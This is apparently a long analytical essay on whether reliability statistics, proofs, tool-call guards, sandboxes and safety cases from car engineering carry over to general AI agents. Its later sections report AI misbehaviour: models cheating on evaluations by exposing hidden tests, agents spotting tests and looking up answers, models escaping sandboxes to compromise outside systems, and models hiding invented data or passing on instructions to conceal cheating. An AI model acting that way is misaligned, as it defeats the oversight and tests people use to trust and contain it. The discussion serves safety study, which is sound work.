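Reliability improves less than accuracy partly because it starts higher and has less room to rise. The least accurate agent fails 83% of its tasks and has a reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate fails 20% and has a reliability of 0.85. From the least to the most accurate agent, the failure rate falls by about three quarters and the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15. Accuracy and reliability have a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15 agents, so they have mostly risen together.

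A bad agent can score well on consistency because failing every time is consistent. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 12.9% accuracy ties for the highest outcome consistency score, 0.84, while GPT-5.5 scores 0.60. Rewarding consistent failure makes some sense because a user can learn to avoid tasks that an agent always fails. But anyone choosing an agent would also need to look at accuracy.

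The Brier score used for predictability has a similar weakness. It is one minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The most accurate agent on GAIA succeeds 79.2% of the time and scores 0.80. It would have scored 0.84 by stating a confidence of 79.2% on every task, but a user couldn't use that confidence to decide which answers to check. If an agent always states its overall accuracy as its confidence, its score also rises as accuracy goes from 50% to 100%, although Rabanser and colleagues wanted metrics that don't depend on accuracy.

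With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time will score 0.2 for consistency on average instead of the correct 0, because five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures, and chance can make the split more uneven. An earlier version of the formula scored consistency too low, giving zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. Outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75% under that version and ranges from 55% to 87% under the current one, although the set of models has also changed.

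The 26 airline tasks are also a small sample. An agent that always solves the same 21 of them has a 95% Wilson interval of 62% to 91%, and repeating the tasks doesn't narrow it. The safety metrics use 130 rollouts, five per task. Even if all were independent and none had contained a severe violation, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.3% on the true rate.

In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider whether reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They think an agent acting alone in high-stakes settings would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that. They concede that a straight-line projection of their reliability scores would reach 100% in three years, but they don't believe it because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability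 to be about as hard as the last. The data can't yet settle this, because no agent in the study has come close to even one tenfold reduction from the weakest agent's starting level.

### Changing the conditions

Perturbation tests carry over to agents more easily than failure rates do, because these tests compare the same agent's performance on the same tasks with and without a change. The changes differ from those used to test a robot. A tester might write a date as "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15", rename a database field, or replace a tidy instruction with a hurried one full of abbreviations.

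Most agents did well when tools failed or formats changed, but rewording the instructions caused more trouble. On GAIA, the agents kept between 66% and 100% of their normal accuracy when the instructions were reworded with the same meaning. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical faults better than rewording.

The test of technical faults may simply have been too easy. The program injects a fault into 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode, it then retries the call up to three times before the agent receives an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. An error therefore reaches the agent in only

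0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

of calls. In a task with 20 calls, there is about a one-in-three chance that the agent has to deal with any error at all.

Rabanser and colleagues also applied each kind of change separately. In Sawada and Kasahara's robot tests, predictions based on such tests were wrong for combined changes in more than a quarter of cases. The agent study doesn't rule out the same problem when an agent works for a hurried user on a redesigned website. Because the agents in both benchmarks work through software tools instead of clicking on a screen, the results also don't cover visual changes, such as a new layout or a different font size.

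### Do long tasks fail at a constant rate?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. This makes task length a possible replacement for miles, and it suggests a simple model. If every minute of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, the probability of completing a task of length T is

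2^(−T/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. The agent would complete 80% of tasks at a length of log₂(1/0.8) × h, or 0.32h.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The constant-risk model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes, or 0.09 of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 therefore failed on short tasks much more often than the constant-risk model predicts, given how well it did on long ones. METR reads both horizons off a single fitted curve, so this compares the prediction with the slope of that curve, not with two separate measurements.

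One explanation is that the risk of failure per minute is constant within a task but differs greatly between tasks. Suppose that in 60% of tasks the agent would succeed half the time at a length of 18 hours, and in the other 40% it would succeed half the time at 29 minutes. Its average success rate would then be 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, as METR found. A user would most need to know which group a task belongs to, and couldn't learn that from the average horizon.

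Neither horizon is much use for estimating high reliability. METR's curve has the form 1 / (1 + (T/h)^b), and the two horizons imply that b is about 0.58. If the curve held for very short tasks, Opus 4.5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 7 seconds. The model with two groups fits the same two horizons but puts the 99% limit at about one minute. An operator who needs 99.9% reliability can't find the limit by extrapolating from either model and has to test the agent directly on many short tasks.

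### When an agent cheats on the test

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

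The model's 50% horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the confidence interval for the standard method doesn't include the estimate from discarding. Such an interval covers chance variation in the results but not disagreement about what the results are. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

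Counting cheating as failure is right for an operator who wants to know how often the agent will do the job properly. But it probably understates what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Both methods depend on METR noticing the cheating, since any it missed counts as success. The wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so a rate measured with one set of instructions may not hold for another.

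METR's work on this model was less independent than a crash investigation, because METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### From observed rates to rare ones

The statistics from earlier sections still apply where testers can agree on what counts as a failure. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, a rate of 8.2% with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14%.

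The interval assumes independent runs. If each group of ten runs shared a task, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the runs would provide about as much information as 33 independent runs, and the interval would widen to roughly 3% to 22%.

Even the wider interval would apply only to more runs of the same kind. An institute that looks for dangerous behaviour has good reason to choose situations that might provoke it. Testers of driverless cars likewise simulate low sun in half their runs, but they can correct the result if they know how often low sun occurs. Nobody knows how often users put agents in situations like the institute's. Safeguards may also differ between tests and ordinary use. Pan and colleagues, citing the institute among others, describe cyber evaluations in which agents got around their containment or affected real systems while ordinary safeguards were weakened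 or off. There is therefore no basis for multiplying 8.2% by a million everyday tasks to predict 82,000 incidents. The true rate in ordinary use could be far lower, or higher if users give their agents more access and leave them running for days.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a method for behaviour too rare to appear in a test. Instead of counting failures, they estimate how likely each test query is to produce the harmful output. If that output is a specific piece of text, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. They then look at how the highest probability in the sample, p, grows with the number of queries, n, and assume that −log p shrinks in proportion to a power of n.

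Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the output, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a third for every tenfold increase in queries, it will be 4 for 10,000 queries, 2.7 for 100,000 and 1.8 for a million. The most dangerous of a million queries would then have about a 1-in-60 chance of producing the output. Counting failures in the same 1,000 test queries would have shown only that the average rate was probably below 3 in 1,000.

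Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict undesirable behaviour at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This is the most promising answer so far to the problem Butler and Finelli posed in 1993, because it draws information from tests that contain no failures. But it assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries and that the trend continues. A user who searches for a dangerous query breaks the first assumption. The method also suits single responses better than long tasks, in which each action changes what the agent sees next.

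### Acting on an old screenshot

A computer-use agent always acts on an earlier view of the screen. If it takes three seconds to choose where to click, the page may change in the meantime. For example, an advertisement may load and push the buttons down, or a dialogue box may open under the pointer.

Suppose such a change happens at random once every ten minutes on average. The chance that one falls within a particular three-second delay is 0.5%. Over a task of 50 clicks, the chance of at least one click on a changed page is

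1 − e^(−50 × 3/600) = 22%.

Most of these clicks would probably only waste time, but a few might delete a file or confirm a payment. Halving the delay would reduce the 22% to 12%.

The problem is easier for an agent that works on a screen than for a car, because most screens don't change while the agent thinks. Just before a click, a fast local program can also compare the area around the button with the agent's screenshot and cancel the click if they differ. Neither helps when the delay itself causes the harm, for example in an auction, or when a colleague is editing the same document.

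Testers will miss these failures if the test page never changes on its own, just as they miss the effects of a driving policy's delay if the simulator pauses while the policy computes. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults such as timeouts and server errors, but they did not change the screen between the agent's observation and its action. A streaming test for agents would keep the page running while the agent computes and judge each click by what was under the pointer when the click arrived.

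### Does the agent recognise the test?

Road testers can usually assume that a car drives the same way whether or not someone is measuring it. Volkswagen violated that assumption by fraudulently programming diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A general AI agent may recognise a test without being programmed to, because it can read the instructions, file names and web pages around it.

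Princeton found this kind of leak in its own GAIA setup. The paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name, and the agents had access to a directory with the answers. In many cases an agent went straight to a website hosting a copy of the benchmark and looked up the answers. Princeton has since removed the name and the answers and blocked common copies. METR likewise observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

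An agent that recognises a test can bias the measured failure rate in either direction. If it looks up the answers, it seems more capable than it is. If it cheats only because it has noticed a scoring program, it may behave better in ordinary work than in the test. The most worrying case is an agent that misbehaves only when it thinks a run is real. Suppose it recognises 90% of test runs as tests, never mistakes real use for a test, and misbehaves in 1% of the runs it thinks are real. The measured failure rate will be about 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate, and adding more test runs will not correct it.

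A test can't measure how often the agent recognises that it is being tested. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the agent's written reasoning, but an agent may recognise a test without writing that it has. They can also replay tasks from real use, or monitor the agent after release, when there is no test to recognise. METR regards the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol as partly reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether such a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour, and a traditional test before release doesn't give them that access.

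## Do proofs, safeguards and safety cases carry over to general AI agents?

A test may not reveal whether an agent is hiding misbehaviour, so a proof or safeguard that works whatever the agent intends would be especially valuable. Engineers can build such protection for a car because they know how it moves, what it can do and where it drives, but they know much less about a general AI agent.

| Method | What it needs | The braking car | A general agent |
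|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A model of the environment and a formal definition of harm | Equations of motion; the distance must never reach zero | Available only for narrow parts of its work |
| Runtime assurance | A bounded set of actions and a safe fallback | A braking command; standing still | Bounded if every action goes through a listed tool; stopping doesn't undo earlier actions |
| Safety case | Declared conditions of use and known hazards | Dry roads in daylight at up to 15 m/s; hitting an obstacle | Users choose the tasks, and developers discover some abilities only after training |

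### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending proofs to general AI. They argue that safety standards for powerful AI should be at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Their proposal has these parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. People may write it by hand, or a program may learn it from data.
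- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The certificate may also be a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

The braking car's proof has the same structure, but its specification is one line long. Verifying an agent requires a world model because harm usually depends on what the agent's outputs lead to. A rule about outputs can forbid an agent from sending a particular command to a power station, but to check that the agent won't cause a blackout, the verifier has to calculate what each command would do to the grid.

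Dalrymple and colleagues also calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Proofs that cover fewer steps are therefore more trustworthy. A later defence of the proposal, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests verifying a short stretch at a time and proving only that a cautious backup controller could still recover, as in the black-box version of Simplex.

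### What the critics doubt

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm is hard to define formally. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. One could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read its beliefs. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may stop reflecting harm once the AI optimises for it, because the AI could also lower that number by discouraging complaints.

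Critics also doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough. Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered only whether its software ran as designed, not whether it would land. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

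The defenders reply that the model has to be cautious rather than exact. For example, a model can correctly say that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. This is a good reply for quantities with known limits, such as a car's braking force, but a weaker one for people. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the world model list a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier show that the AI is safe under all of them. If the recipient of an email might do anything, hardly any email is provably harmless. A narrower set makes a proof possible, but that set is a guess about what people will do, and the guarantee doesn't cover behaviour outside it.

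Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. The braking proofs were slow even for far smaller networks, which supports his objection. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise concludes that current methods cannot provide strong assurance about how the most capable AI systems will behave.

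Some theorists go further and claim that the goal is impossible. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed verifier that never certifies a violation must fail to certify some sufficiently complex behaviour that complies. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that developers cannot maximise both generality and certifiable safety. These arguments rule out a verifier that is right about every possible system, but they don't rule out proving one particular system safe or rejecting every action that the verifier can't certify. Rejecting uncertified actions would be safe but might block a lot of useful work.

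### Narrow properties and checkable outputs

The proponents' best answer to the size of the networks is to verify the outputs instead of the networks. If the verifier can show that an output meets the specification, it doesn't matter how the AI produced it. For example, an AI could translate a program from C into Rust and supply a proof that both versions do the same thing. Finding the proof may be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check it.

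They also suggest starting with properties that are easy to specify, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a more ambitious proposal, that synthesisers should have to prove their DNA is safe for humans, which he says would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The two positions are compatible, since a machine can compare a DNA sequence with a list exactly. But the list won't include a pathogen that nobody has identified, and an attacker may alter a listed one just enough to avoid a match.

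Narrow proofs are still useful. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that securing only the formally definable parts of a computer system substantially reduces the ways an agent could exploit it. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but he objects to treating this as a substitute for making general AI safe. Machine learning will remain better at some tasks, and a user can turn an AI tool into an agent with a simple loop. A proof that nobody can log in to a server without a password does not cover the advice that an agent on the server gives.

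### What the research programmes have shown

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

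The programme's plans have since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled a plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team because general models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA later also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems. It had assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and now considers that assumption false.

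Ammann says in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools that help AI agents produce verified software, and its first applications will be in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call it a failure. One of its teams has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. But the thesis mostly sets out aims, and its main example of verified software that withstood attack comes from an earlier American programme, HACMS. Verified components there, including the core of an operating system, held up when testers repeatedly attacked real systems, one of them a helicopter with people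 aboard. This is strong evidence for verified software, but it doesn't show that anyone can verify a general agent.

### Rules for tool calls

Runtime assurance avoids the problem of verifying the agent, because it needs to control only what the agent can do. A car's monitor checks each braking command. For an agent, a guard can check each tool call:

1. The agent proposes a call, such as deleting a table in a database.
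2. The guard converts it into a fixed format that names the operation and its target.
3. It compares the call with written rules.
4. It carries out the call, refuses it or asks a person.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks for money laundering. The agent is allowed to flag suspicious transactions and file reports, but not to approve loans or carry out trades. Writing these rules into the agent's instructions gives weaker protection, because the agent might ignore them. Pan and colleagues recommend gates that the agent cannot waive, and permissions as tight as those for an untrusted account.

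Operators can exactly enforce the rule that an agent must never delete production data, the data a business runs on, by giving the agent a database account that can read and add records but can't change or remove them. The database then rejects any forbidden operation, whatever the agent intends. A guard that looks for the word "delete" is easy to get around, because the agent could overwrite every record with blanks or run a script that does the deleting. However, the restricted account also blocks legitimate deletions, such as a customer's request to erase personal data, and the restriction fails if the agent obtains an administrator's password.

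The rule "Do not mislead the customer" has no such enforcement point. Pan and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A guard could compare every quoted price with the airline's records, but a reply can mislead without a false price, for example by leaving out a deadline. A second AI model could judge whether a reply is misleading, but then the guard also depends on learned perception. If the agent misleads 1% of a million customers and the second model catches 90% of those cases, 1,000 customers still receive misleading replies.

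Even a guard with an exact rule depends on the data it receives. Tuan and Sanyal tested an agent at a Vietnamese bank without letting it make real decisions. It handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a misconfigured rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese letters. Similarly, a car's monitor can apply a correct braking condition to a wrong distance.

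Checking written rules is fast. Tuan and Sanyal report that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit enforces its rules in less than a millisecond, a negligible delay for an agent that takes seconds to choose an action. Wrong refusals can be a much bigger problem, because they can stop the agent from completing its task. If a guard wrongly blocks 1% of permitted calls and its errors are independent, 18% of tasks that take 20 calls will contain at least one wrong refusal. A guard's violation rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the guard's effect on task success.

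Developers can also prove that a guard enforces its rules, without analysing the agent. *Containment Verification* (2026) takes this approach, and its guarantee holds only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified guard. The paper also describes how a proof can succeed without protecting anything. Suppose a rule requires every address in an email's "external recipients" field to be on an approved list. If the email program never fills in that field, no message can break the rule, and the agent can write to anyone. The paper proposes also checking that every safety rule applies to some situation the system can reach.

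### Is undoing an action like braking?

A guard also needs a safe fallback. An agent can usually stop safely between two actions, more easily than a car can stop on a motorway. But stopping prevents only further harm. If the agent has already changed a thousand records, somebody has to restore them, so the main fallback for an agent is the ability to undo what it has done.

This suggests a rule like the car's switching condition. The agent may act freely as long as operators can still reverse everything it has done, and it needs a person's approval for anything irreversible. Operators can easily restore a file from a backup, but they can't make a published password secret again, and whether they can reverse a payment depends on the bank and the recipient.

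An action must also remain reversible until somebody has noticed the mistake and responded. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in monitoring its own models, aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a possible problem becoming apparent. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent that acts every three seconds can take 1,200 actions in that hour.

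Operators can gain time by delaying the effects of an agent's action. If an email server holds an agent's messages for two hours, staff who respond within one hour can still cancel them. This gives software agents an advantage over cars, which can't postpone a collision this way. But some work loses its value if delayed. Operators can also restore a backup, but this erases correct changes that other people have made since, and it doesn't bring back goods that a warehouse shipped because of a wrong record.

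### Containment can also fail

A guard on tool calls can't stop an agent that reaches the outside world by another route, so developers run agents in sandboxes, restricted computing environments meant to block such routes. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

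A sandbox has its own failure rate, like a car's backup controller. On 20 September, another OpenAI model exploited a misconfigured setting to reach the internet, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). The company suspended training for the rest of the month. It has since decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages and simulated websites instead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had questioned whether this separation was worthwhile, because research teams might have to work inside the data centres.

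OpenAI now combines isolation with monitoring, alignment training and limits on what its systems can do. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. These layers can still fail together from a common cause. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending model is closely related to the one it monitors, both may overlook the same weakness.

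### Safety cases for frontier AI

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. According to its November 2026 account, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before its public release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of the model's alignment, the argument for safety relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, the argument depends more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the product.

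Staged release resembles a carmaker's gradual rollout and lets reviewers stop a model before the public can use it. OpenAI says it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the reviewers it names are its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This review is internal, so it has the same weakness as Waymo's approvals. Outsiders also have no equivalent of Waymo's crash statistics to check the results against.

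*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate on safety cases for frontier AI "nascent". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the traditional safety-case method fits such systems badly because it assumes a clear boundary around the system, a stable design and known ways of failing. But developers of general AI discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and a supplier may change a model without telling the companies that rent it.

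Lee and colleagues offer templates for these problems. One is for arguing that a new system adds no unacceptable risk compared with whatever it replaces. This is useful when nobody can say what the correct answers are, but the older system may never have been shown to be safe. They also discuss work that uses inability arguments, in which developers argue that a model cannot cause a particular harm, such as a serious cyberattack. The evidence comes from tests in which the model tried and failed to do this. An inability argument can be strong for a weak model, but it no longer holds once better training, instructions or tools give the model the missing ability.

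Declaring conditions of use is easier if the agent has a specific job. Tuan and Sanyal's "operational envelope" lists an agent's permitted actions, its subject areas, the rules it must follow and how much it may do without approval. They generated tests from formal descriptions of four industries and their regulations. These covered 48% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33% for tests built around imagined users, but the method had no statistically reliable advantage over asking a language model for tests. The envelope could support a safety case for an agent that investigates money laundering, but an assistant that accepts any task has no comparable boundary.

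### When the system adapts to the safeguard

The greatest difference between a car and a capable agent is that the agent might look for situations in which its safeguards fail. A car's faults don't respond to its safeguards. Low sun may blind a camera, but the sun's position doesn't depend on whether the monitor would also fail.

There is some evidence that AI models conceal misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour. Hürriyet Daily News describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. In another case, from The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating. OpenAI warns that the reports don't show how common such behaviour is. The reports make it unsafe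 to assume that failures will be accidental, though they don't show that a model has carried out a long-term plan to defeat its safeguards.

Failure rates that assume random behaviour can understate the risk from an agent that acts strategically. Suppose one in a million possible harmful plans would get past every safeguard. If the agent picks a plan at random, the safeguards stop it 999,999 times in a million. But if it can privately try 3 million random plans against a copy of the safeguards, the rule of three gives it a 95% chance of finding one that works. Training can carry out a similar search even if the model doesn't intend it, because a model that earns a reward by breaking a rule becomes more likely to break it again. InfoCom reports months of incidents in which models broke into outside systems to look for answers to their training tasks.

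On one view, engineering methods do not carry over to general AI agents. Failure rates, redundancy calculations and most safety cases assume that a system behaves in use as it did in tests. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can hardly rule out an agent that recognises the test and behaves well only during it. An opponent may also be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They conclude that powerful AI will need guarantees based on a model of the world, but nobody can yet provide such guarantees for a general agent.

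The opposing view is that security engineers have always dealt with opponents who adapt. They assume that the opponent is intelligent, rather than estimating how often a burglar will choose the right door. They limit what the opponent can reach, pay people to attack the system before a real opponent does, and make it hard to search for a plan that works. In the example above, if the agent has to try its plans on the real safeguards and operators shut it down at the first alarm, its chance of success falls back to one in a million.

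The security view is more convincing for exact limits, such as a database account that can't delete anything, because these don't depend on the agent's intentions. It is less convincing for an agent that needs broad access to do its job, because security engineers mostly try to keep opponents out, and such an agent is already inside, like an employee with keys. Ordinary security also tolerates some break-ins because organisations can usually recover from them, but this tolerance isn't acceptable where a single failure could be catastrophic.

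How much a test of safeguards shows depends largely on whether the people and programs attacking them are at least as capable as the agent they contain. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its training systems, and InfoCom reports that these exercises exposed a series of weaknesses. A failed escape attempt shows only that those models found no way out, so the exercise has to be repeated for each more capable model, which may itself be the only attacker strong enough to make the test meaningful.
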